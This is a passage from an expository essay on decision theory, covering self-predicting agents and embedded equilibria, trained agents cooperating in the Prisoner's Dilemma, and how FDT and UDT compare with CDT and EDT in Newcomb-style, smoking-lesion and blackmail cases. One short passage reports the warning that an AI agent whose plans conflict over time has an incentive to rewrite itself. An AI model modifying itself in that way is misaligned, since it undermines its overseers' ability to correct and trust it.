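Most learning agents keep their beliefs about the world separate from their own policy. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that also predict their own actions. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a "universe" that includes its own policy, the environment and any other agents. When the agent considers an action, it updates its beliefs as if it had just learned that it would take that action. If the universes where it cooperates are mostly ones where the other agent does too, its own cooperation is evidence that the other agent will cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues describe this as a form of EDT.

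In their main example, two identical agents repeatedly play the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section but care only about the current round, so neither has a reason to fear retaliation. The agents don't know that they are identical. Each initially assigns some probability to the other being an exact copy, and otherwise thinks the other's policy was drawn independently from a large set.

If the other agent is a copy, an agent gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. If it isn't, the agent gets 1 less by cooperating than by defecting, whatever the other does. An agent therefore cooperates when it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to be a copy. Suppose both agents start with this probability at 25%, and an independent policy would match an agent's action half the time in each of the first few rounds. Both defect in the first round, and because their actions match, the probability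 rises to 40%. They defect again and it rises to 57%, so they cooperate from the third round on.

Some independent policies also defect in every round, so agents that see only mutual defection can never rule them out. If the agents initially assign too low a probability to facing a copy, they defect forever. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high initial probability on grounds of simplicity, since the description of a universe with two identical agents is roughly half as long as that of one with two different agents of similar complexity.

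Two new solution concepts describe where such agents end up. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including what each act would indicate about the other agents, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. In an embedded equilibrium, the agents also share one rule for what an act that nobody takes would have indicated.

Nash equilibrium corresponds to the rule that the others' policies would have been the same if one player had chosen differently, so every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium under that rule. Under another rule, if one twin had defected, the other would have too. Mutual cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma is then an embedded equilibrium, although it is never a Nash equilibrium.

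Meulemans and colleagues prove that, in repeated games, their agents come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium if each starts by giving the truth positive probability. If they also start with the same beliefs, their behaviour approaches that of an embedded equilibrium. But agents whose beliefs about themselves and others are independent end up close to a Nash equilibrium.

The twins' cooperation depends on each agent being unsure of its own policy. Within any one universe, the agents choose independently given what has happened so far. Suppose an agent had learned that it and its twin each cooperate 90% of the time. It would then learn nothing new about its twin from its choice in the next round, so it would defect. An agent that keeps exploring will gather this kind of evidence, because it will see rounds in which it defected and its twin didn't. The agents in the example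 avoid this because their policies are deterministic. Once they settle on cooperation, they never defect, so they never test whether their twin would defect too. Bell and colleagues' learners keep testing this, which is why they end up with Nash equilibria even against exact copies.

### Correlated beliefs or something more

An embedded equilibrium is much closer to Spohn's dependency equilibrium than to a correlated equilibrium, because a player's beliefs about the others can change with the act she considers. Meulemans and colleagues prove that every dependency equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium in which the players first receive private, correlated messages.

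Meulemans and colleagues also show that an agent can reach the same behaviour without predicting itself. Suppose an ordinary Bayesian agent doesn't assume that its opponent chooses independently, and one of its hypotheses is that the environment copies its actions. If it gives this hypothesis the same initial probability that the self-predicting agent gives to facing a copy, it will cooperate under the same conditions. It wrongly believes that its cooperation makes the other agent cooperate, but nothing it observes contradicts this. Once agents can hold such hypotheses, the subjective embedded equilibria are mathematically the same as the subjective equilibria of ordinary Bayesian agents. For agents that just maximise expected reward, they call the difference "mainly philosophical". It could matter for agents that explore to reduce their uncertainty, because self-predicting agents and ordinary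 Bayesian agents are uncertain about different things.

Subjective embedded equilibrium also excludes very little in this general setting. Any combination of deterministic policies qualifies for some set of beliefs, since each agent may believe that any deviation would be disastrous and so never try one. Embedded equilibrium is more restrictive, but someone has to supply its shared rule, as with the closest-state function for translucent players.

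So as solution concepts, these equilibria add little to games in which a player's beliefs about others vary with her own act. The framework's main contribution is to explain where such beliefs could come from. Larrouy and Lecouteux complained that standard game theory takes players' prior beliefs as given. In this framework, the correlation follows from a preference for simple hypotheses and grows with evidence that the agents behave alike. But the explanation applies to ideal agents that no computer could run. Their predictions of one another are consistent only because they all consult the same imaginary oracle, whose answers are already consistent with one another.

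### Experiments with trained agents

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained practical agents similar to these. Small neural networks learned to predict their own actions, observations and rewards in a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma, then favoured the actions their predictions rated highest. A second group of agents used a standard reinforcement learning method without such predictions. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy. The fixed strategy set the probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Nobody told the agents which kind of opponent they faced.

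On average over ten training runs, both groups learned to cooperate with other learners. The agents ended up defecting against each other when Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies, and also when the agents knew from the start whom they were facing.

That last result suggests that something other than recognising a similar agent made the agents cooperate. Weis and colleagues trace the cooperation to extortion. An agent that plays against varied strategies learns to work out its opponent's strategy during a game and adapt to it. This exposes it to extortion, because an opponent can reward it for cooperating while taking the larger share. When two extortionate agents meet, each pushes the other towards cooperating. In a separate test that started with two extortionate agents, the self-predicting ones became cooperative, while those using the standard method sometimes went back to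 defecting. All of this depends on repeated play, so it is evidence about ordinary repeated games more than about predictor problems.

Weis and colleagues call the end point of training a "predictive equilibrium", in which each agent's model predicts the data that its own policy helps to generate as well as any available model can. This is a subjective embedded equilibrium if the model is perfect. With an imperfect model, training may stop at a point where small changes to the model can't improve it but larger ones could.

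*The AI in the Mirror* studies self-recognition in language models using a repeated Public Goods game. Repetition makes it hard to tell why a model cooperates with its copies, because it could be trying to influence what they do in later rounds. A single-round game would remove that motive. An experimenter could run two versions of it that differ only in whether the instructions describe the other player as a copy.

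## Deciding what the alternative decision theories add

CDT and EDT agents choose acts. A functional decision theory (FDT) agent chooses the output of its decision procedure, and an updateless decision theory (UDT) agent chooses a whole policy before observing anything. Supporters of FDT and UDT say that these agents do better in predictor problems. This might be because they act as if they had committed to a policy in advance, because they find the best of several ratifiable policies, or because they have an account of what else would differ if their procedure gave another output. A game can already provide some of these advantages.

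### How FDT and UDT choose

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) treats an agent as running a fixed mathematical function that takes in beliefs and observations and returns an act. Let *F*(*x*) be the output when the agent observes *x*. A CDT agent that has observed *x* picks the act *a* with the highest expected utility E(*U* | do(*A* = *a*), *x*), where "do" means setting a variable from outside without changing its causes. An FDT agent picks the *a* with the highest E(*U* | do(*F*(*x*) = *a*)). Setting the function's output also changes anything else that depends on that output.

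Yudkowsky and Soares call this subjunctive dependence and compare it to two distant calculators that both add 6,288 and 1,048. Neither causes the other to show 7,336, but if the sum had a different answer, both would show it. Their colours are not linked in this way. Even if both happen to be pink, one could have been green without changing the other. Newcomb's predictor has an accurate model of the agent's decision function, so when an FDT agent imagines acting differently, it also imagines a different forecast. If the predictor is 99% accurate, the agent values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000.

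A CDT agent treats the observation *x* as a fact about the world, whereas an FDT agent uses *x* only to identify which output it is choosing. The FDT agent therefore still considers cases in which it would have observed something else.

UDT is older. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, imagines an agent that knows its own source code and considers what would follow logically if that code returned one output instead of another. Any program that runs the same code on the same input would receive the same output. A later version, which McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out as a formula, evaluates every possible mapping *f* from inputs to outputs. The agent computes

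EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) *U*(*E*),

where *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability that events take the course *E* if the agent implements *f*. It finds the best mapping, then looks up the output for the input it has received. This is the ex ante optimal policy.

Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of FDT that chooses whole policies, though they use the simpler one in their examples. The main remaining difference is in how agents assess consequences. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, an online reference article, UDT agents condition on their choice, as EDT agents do, whereas FDT agents use interventions, as CDT agents do.

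### Choosing a policy in advance

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe an AI agent that trades stocks and a researcher who can predict it perfectly from its source code. The researcher has a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is quite sure the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing, so a CDT agent pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus, which he would not have done if the agent had a policy of refusing.

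Game theorists get both results from ordinary games. If the agent moves last, then in the subgame-perfect equilibrium the researcher releases the virus and the agent pays. If the agent can first commit to refusing, and the researcher sees the commitment, the agent commits and loses nothing. A UDT agent behaves as if it had made that commitment. *Updateless Decision Theory* describes part of the theory as dropping the requirement of subgame perfection, because a costly threat can be part of the best policy if the agent rarely has to carry it out.

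The policy itself is not new, but the alternative theories add the claim that an agent should follow it even if it never had a chance to commit. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if committing is rational, then so is predictably acting as though one had committed, which also saves the resources and foresight that real commitments require. They add that a CDT agent would choose to stop using CDT for future predictor problems, which they count against it as a theory of rational choice. Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept this inconsistency over time as rational.

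*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* offers a way to avoid the dispute by treating the recommendations as coming from a separate consideration, something like cooperating with one's past self, rather than from decision theory. A causal decision theorist could accept that consideration as people accept reasons to keep promises.

The dispute has practical consequences for AI systems that can rewrite themselves. *Updateless Decision Theory* warns that an agent whose plans conflict over time has an incentive to modify itself, and that self-modification is risky. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) examines when agents keep their properties over time, and studies several versions of UDT with that question in mind.

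### Picking the best ratifiable policy

Dai's original version of UDT chose one output at a time, so an agent could fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result, and offers it a choice of $10 or $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen after the other result, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. If the agent thinks there is less than a one-third chance that its other run would choose $20, it does better to choose $10. Both runs may reason this way and end up with $10. An agent that compares whole mappings from coin results to choices always chooses $20.

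The two runs face a coordination game with equilibria at $10 and $20, and the later version of UDT selects the better one. Dai, quoted in *UDT1.01 The Story So Far*, had assumed that choosing each output well would produce the best overall strategy, until he found a counterexample. The absentminded driver who keeps leaving at the first exit has the same problem. A game theorist can solve it without a new decision theory by adding the rule that a player with several copies picks the equilibrium that is best for all of them.

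EDT often selects the better policy too, but not always. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent choosing between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes the agent take the option it would otherwise have rejected, and it then needs a $1,000 check-up. If an EDT agent is almost sure that it will take the $1, it regards taking the $100 as evidence of a cosmic ray, so it takes the $1, which confirms its expectation. CDT and FDT agents take the $100.

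The selection rule is harder to apply when the other players have different interests. In chicken, a driver benefits from a policy of always going straight if the other driver foresees it and swerves. If both drivers choose that policy, they crash. Two copies of one program can avoid this by comparing only outcomes where they act alike, but two different programs need another rule to decide which one adapts.

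### What would differ if the procedure gave another output

Commitment and selection don't specify which parts of the world vary with an agent's policy. The closest-state function and the dependence function do, but the modeller has to supply both. FDT's principle for specifying them is to change everything that computes the agent's function, along with its effects, and hold the rest fixed.

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) argue that CDT agents make obvious mistakes because they ignore this dependence. They adapt an example from Ahmed, a variant of Death in Damascus in which the man values his life at $1,000. For $1, he can buy a truly random coin that Death can't predict and flip it to pick the city. Buying the coin raises his chance of surviving from zero to one half.

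A CDT agent values buying the coin at $499, but whatever it believes about where Death is, it values going to at least one of the cities at $500 or more, so it doesn't buy. FDT and EDT agents expect Death to be in whichever city they choose, so they compare $499 with $0 and buy the coin. This is a better argument against CDT than Newcomb's problem, because fewer people would defend refusing the coin. The difficulty usually doesn't show up in ordinary games, because players can randomise for free in a way that no opponent can predict.

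### Seeing the money first

The following table compares the theories' recommendations in four cases.

| Case | CDT | EDT | FDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both boxes are transparent and full | Take both | Take both | Take one | Take one |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Refrain, on a simple reading | Smoke | Smoke, if the lesion doesn't vary with the policy |
| Predictor uses DNA from birth | Take both | Take one | Depends on how the predictor uses the DNA | Depends on how the agent assesses consequences |
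| Agent has simulated its predictor | Take both | Take both | Take one, if the forecast still varies with its output | Take one, on the same condition |

In the first case, both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, puts $1,000,000 in the large box if she predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 if both boxes were full. The agent sees the contents before choosing. If both boxes are full, taking both pays $1,001,000 and taking only the large one pays $1,000,000, so CDT and EDT agents take both.

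An FDT agent evaluates its output for the observation "both full" without assuming that it will make that observation. Suppose it would take both boxes if the large one were empty. Taking only the large box when both are full is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, while taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. FDT and UDT agents therefore leave the $1,000 behind even when they see that both boxes are full.

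CDT and EDT agents would both commit to taking one box if they could do so before the prediction, so commitment accounts for the whole difference. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the case to one from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a driver will rescue a stranded hitchhiker only if she predicts that he will pay her $1,000 once they reach the city. Many people think he should pay, though his problem has the same structure as the one with the boxes. If the predictor works by showing two full boxes to a copy of the agent, the agent may be that copy, so CDT with thirding also recommends taking one box, as Taylor's theorem implies.

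*On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique from 2018, accepts that one-boxers leave richer but denies that this makes them rational, because an agent facing two full boxes is guaranteed $1,000 more by taking both. On this view, the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a predictor could do that, for instance by paying only people who choose the alphabetically first option because it comes first. But they reply that Newcomb's predictor responds to what people will choose, not how they reach that choice, so any agent can earn the million by predictably taking one box. This reply shows that the problem doesn't single out a theory for punishment, but it doesn't settle the two sides' disagreement about whether to judge an act by the policy it belongs to.

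### The smoking lesion

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the smoking lesion problem, 99% of people with the lesion get a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of everyone else. The agent values the harmless pleasure of smoking at $1,000 and avoiding cancer at $1,000,000. Recast as a game, the problem has only one player, the agent, and chance determines whether the agent has the lesion.

Yudkowsky and Soares show that an EDT agent's models of Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem differ only in their variable names, so it refrains from smoking for the same reason that it takes one box. A CDT agent's models also differ only in their variable names, and it smokes and takes both boxes. An FDT agent needs a different model for each problem, because the predictor's forecast depends on the agent's decision function and the cancer doesn't, so it takes one box and smokes.

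A CDT agent also distinguishes Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion if it can make commitments early enough. Before the prediction, it would commit to taking one box, but it would never commit to not smoking. The smoking lesion is therefore a reason to prefer FDT to EDT, but not to CDT.

A UDT agent smokes if it considers only the logical consequences of its output, as in Dai's first proposal, since the lesion doesn't run the agent's code. If it instead conditions on its policy and thinks people with such policies are more likely to have the lesion, it may refrain. Planning in advance doesn't help, because the correlation existed before the agent observed anything.

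Yudkowsky and Soares call the smoking lesion problem badly confused and suggest that philosophers abandon it. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking would no longer indicate a lesion. The problem also requires the agent to be unsure of its own desires. They prefer a blackmail case in which an EDT agent goes wrong even with perfect self-knowledge. A homeowner hears a rumour of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't.

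Once the letter arrives, paying is evidence that there are no termites, so an EDT agent pays. CDT and FDT agents refuse, because paying doesn't remove termites. But an EDT agent that chose its policy before the letter arrived would also refuse. If the chance of termites is 10%, refusing costs $100,000 on average and paying costs $100,900. Here too, committing in advance is enough to correct EDT, though it isn't enough in the smoking lesion problem.

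### A DNA sample taken at birth

In this version of Newcomb's problem, chance determines the agent's DNA, the predictor reads it and either fills the opaque box or leaves it empty, and the agent chooses decades later. Commitment can't help because no plan the agent makes can change its DNA, so a CDT agent takes both boxes at any age. An EDT agent takes only the opaque box if its choice is still evidence about its DNA given everything else it knows.

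FDT's recommendation depends on how the predictor uses the DNA sample. If she can work out from it how the agent will reason as an adult, her forecast contains a model of the agent's decision procedure, so the agent should take one box. If she has only found a gene that tends to accompany one-boxing, the gene is like the lesion, and the agent should take both boxes.

Many predictors would fall between these cases. Suppose the predictor forecasts whatever most earlier carriers of the agent's gene variant chose in the same problem. If 60% of them used the agent's decision procedure, its output determined the majority, so an FDT agent takes one box. If only 10% used it and 70% took both boxes for other reasons, the forecast would be the same whatever the procedure's output, so an FDT agent takes both. A UDT agent that considers only logical consequences makes the same choices as the FDT agent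 in each case, but one that conditions on its policy may take one box in all of them.

The predictor could be equally accurate in every version, and a type space could represent each version with the same table of probabilities. FDT distinguishes between the versions by the reason the forecast and the choice agree, which the game doesn't include.

### An agent that can simulate its predictor

Suppose instead that the predictor is a short program and the agent has enough computing power to run it before choosing. If the predictor also ran the agent, both might run forever, so it has to analyze the agent's code in a way that takes less computation. As a game, this is the transparent-box problem with an extra first move, in which the agent decides whether to look.

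CDT and EDT agents that have looked inside the opaque box take both boxes, so a predictor that can foresee this leaves it empty. An EDT agent would rather not look, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that it would even pay for a blindfold in the transparent-box problem. The problem can't include an agent that runs the predictor's program and then does the opposite of the forecast, because no forecast about that agent can be right.

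The recommendations of FDT and UDT depend on how the agent treats what it has calculated. If it treats the forecast as an observation, it compares policies that cover both possible forecasts and takes one box. But the forecast is also a mathematical fact about a program. If the agent works out that fact first and then considers the consequences of each of its possible outputs, the forecast is the same either way, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. A predictor that can foresee this leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent ends up with less money than if it had been unable to calculate the forecast.

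Someone therefore has to specify which mathematical facts the agent may hold fixed while it considers its options. Dai left this to a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which he assumed the agent had. An owner who chooses the program before the predictor reads it has an easier problem. She can submit a program that never looks and always takes one box, and CDT gives her a good reason to.

### Spohn's causal case for one-boxing

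Spohn defended two-boxing for decades before changing his mind. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues that causal decision theorists should take one box. He begins with a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, in which a scientist offers someone $10,000 if, by midnight, he intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make him ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks whether he has the intention, and if he does, he gets the money whether or not he later drinks the toxin.

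If the person waits until noon to decide, he has no reason to drink, and since he knows this the night before, he can't intend to. But the scientist asked him to decide before midnight. That decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, and $10,000 is worth a few hours of illness. He should therefore decide to drink, and then drink without reconsidering.

Most causal diagrams contain the act but not the decision behind it. Spohn adds the decision as a separate variable. In Newcomb's problem, if the decision causes both the act and the prediction, deciding to take one box causes the predictor to fill that box. A diagram without the decision seems to need an arrow running backwards in time from the act to the prediction, because it omits their common cause.

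He illustrates the point with two variants of the smoking lesion problem. If a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, someone with the desire may as well smoke. If the desire itself causes cancer by some other route, a rational person should not have the desire, and so should not smoke.

Newcomb's agent usually hears about the boxes only after the prediction, so its decision seems to come too late to affect it. Spohn answers that a rational agent may have been committed to one-boxing all along, just as people have long believed there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having thought about it. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. Neal objects that Spohn's answer conflicts with common sense, since people can reconsider a view and reach a different one.

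Spohn's reasoning is sound when the decision comes before the prediction, but an ordinary game can represent that decision as a first move that the predictor observes. His reasoning applies better to a fixed program than to a person, because the code that the predictor examines already determines how the deliberation will end. It doesn't help against a predictor that uses a DNA sample taken at birth, since no decision by the agent could have caused the sample. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb’s Paradox* replies to Spohn and argues for one-boxing in a different way, by adding non-causal knowledge to a causal model.

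### Where CDT and FDT still disagree

Neal thinks CDT is enough given a concrete description of the predictor, and FDT often leads to the same choices. An FDT agent takes one box against a simulator, as does a CDT agent that may be the simulated copy. Like CDT, FDT takes both boxes against a statistical predictor whose forecast doesn't depend on the agent's procedure.

CDT and FDT disagree when a forecast depends on the agent's decision procedure but the agent knows that it isn't a copy. Suppose a predictor proves from a program's code, without running it, that the program will take one box. Neal's argument gives the program no reason to think it might be a simulation, so CDT recommends taking both boxes. FDT recommends taking one, because the proof would have had a different conclusion if the procedure's output had been different. The theories also disagree if the predictor did run a copy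 but the real agent can tell from some detail that it is real, or if copies care only about their own money.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might think it could be a forecast in the predictor's mind. Their suggestion would remove some of this disagreement, but the agent would then need to know which forecasts respond to its choice, which FDT was meant to tell it.

### The missing theory of logical counterfactuals

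FDT agents have to consider what would happen if their decision function gave an output that it doesn't give. For a deterministic program with a fixed input, this is like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 isn't 7,336. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so logic alone can't show which other facts would change. That requires a theory of logical counterfactuals. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that there is no full theory of these counterfactuals, or of how similar two algorithms must be to count as linked.

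Asking what would happen if the agent used a different decision function runs into the same difficulty. As Yudkowsky and Soares explain, the predictor examined the function the agent actually uses. To keep the forecast accurate, the agent would have to imagine the predictor treating the agent's actual function as if it behaved like the other one, which again contradicts a mathematical fact.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider this more a technical problem than a philosophical one. Mathematicians can reason about what would follow if a conjecture were false, even though its falsehood may be a contradiction. An agent also doesn't need a general theory, only an answer to how a forecast would change with the agent's output. Soares and Levinstein add that the answer is clear in the cases they discuss, because two runs of one function on the same input must agree, whatever the right theory is.

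The comparison with mathematicians is only partly convincing. Someone who doesn't know whether a conjecture is true can treat both possibilities as open, but an agent that has already worked out its own output can't. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that CDT also needs someone to supply a causal model, but they admit that CDT's foundations are firmer. Researchers can infer causes from observation and experiment, but nobody has an equivalent method for subjunctive dependence. A developer could change a program and record how the forecast changes, but that shows how the predictor treats a different program.

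The reply is strongest for exact copies, but a game with imperfect recall can often yield the same policy for them without assuming anything impossible. For a twin that only resembles the agent, applying FDT requires an estimate of how the two vary together, as Cooper and colleagues' games do, and FDT's principle doesn't provide one.

### Comparing theories by their effects

Sjölander complains that writers often call one decision theory better than another without saying how they measure performance, and cites Levinstein and Soares among his examples. He takes the point of view of a policy-maker who could get a whole population to follow a decision theory *d*, perhaps through education. He measures performance by E(*U*(*d*)), the average utility that would result.

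He also proposes a new theory, personal decision theory. He defines CDT as choosing the act with the best average effect in the population, whereas someone following personal decision theory chooses the act with the best expected effect for himself. Suppose 60% of people would have a utility of 1 if they smoked and 0 if they didn't, and the reverse is true of everyone else. If everyone followed CDT with correct beliefs, they would all smoke, and their average utility would be 0.6. If they followed personal decision theory, each would make the choice that suits him, and the average would be 1.

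Sjölander proves that personal decision theory is optimal on his measure if the relevant beliefs are correct and a decision theory affects utility only through the acts it leads to. The first condition is very demanding, because each person must know exactly what each act would bring him. Many causal decision theorists would say that CDT already concerns the agent's own outcomes, and Sjölander suspects that some writers have understood it that way.

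Newcomb's problem can violate the second assumption, because the predictor may respond to the agent's decision theory. Let Δ be how much more likely the predictor is to forecast two-boxing if everyone follows CDT than if everyone follows EDT. CDT's followers gain the extra $1,000 but lose Δ × $1,000,000 on average, so CDT does better than EDT only if Δ is below 0.001. Sjölander assumes that theories recommending the same act lead to the same forecasts. Personal decision theory, which also recommends two-boxing, therefore does exactly as well as CDT, and any theory that always recommends one box does exactly as well as EDT.

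If the predictor uses DNA from birth, teaching people a different decision theory can't change the forecast. Δ is then zero, and CDT does better by $1,000 however accurate the predictor has been. If the predictor reads an AI agent's code after the developer has chosen its decision theory, Δ can be close to 1, and a theory that recommends one-boxing does better by nearly $999,000. The developer can therefore use Δ to choose which theory to install, but that means choosing by the causal effects of installing it.
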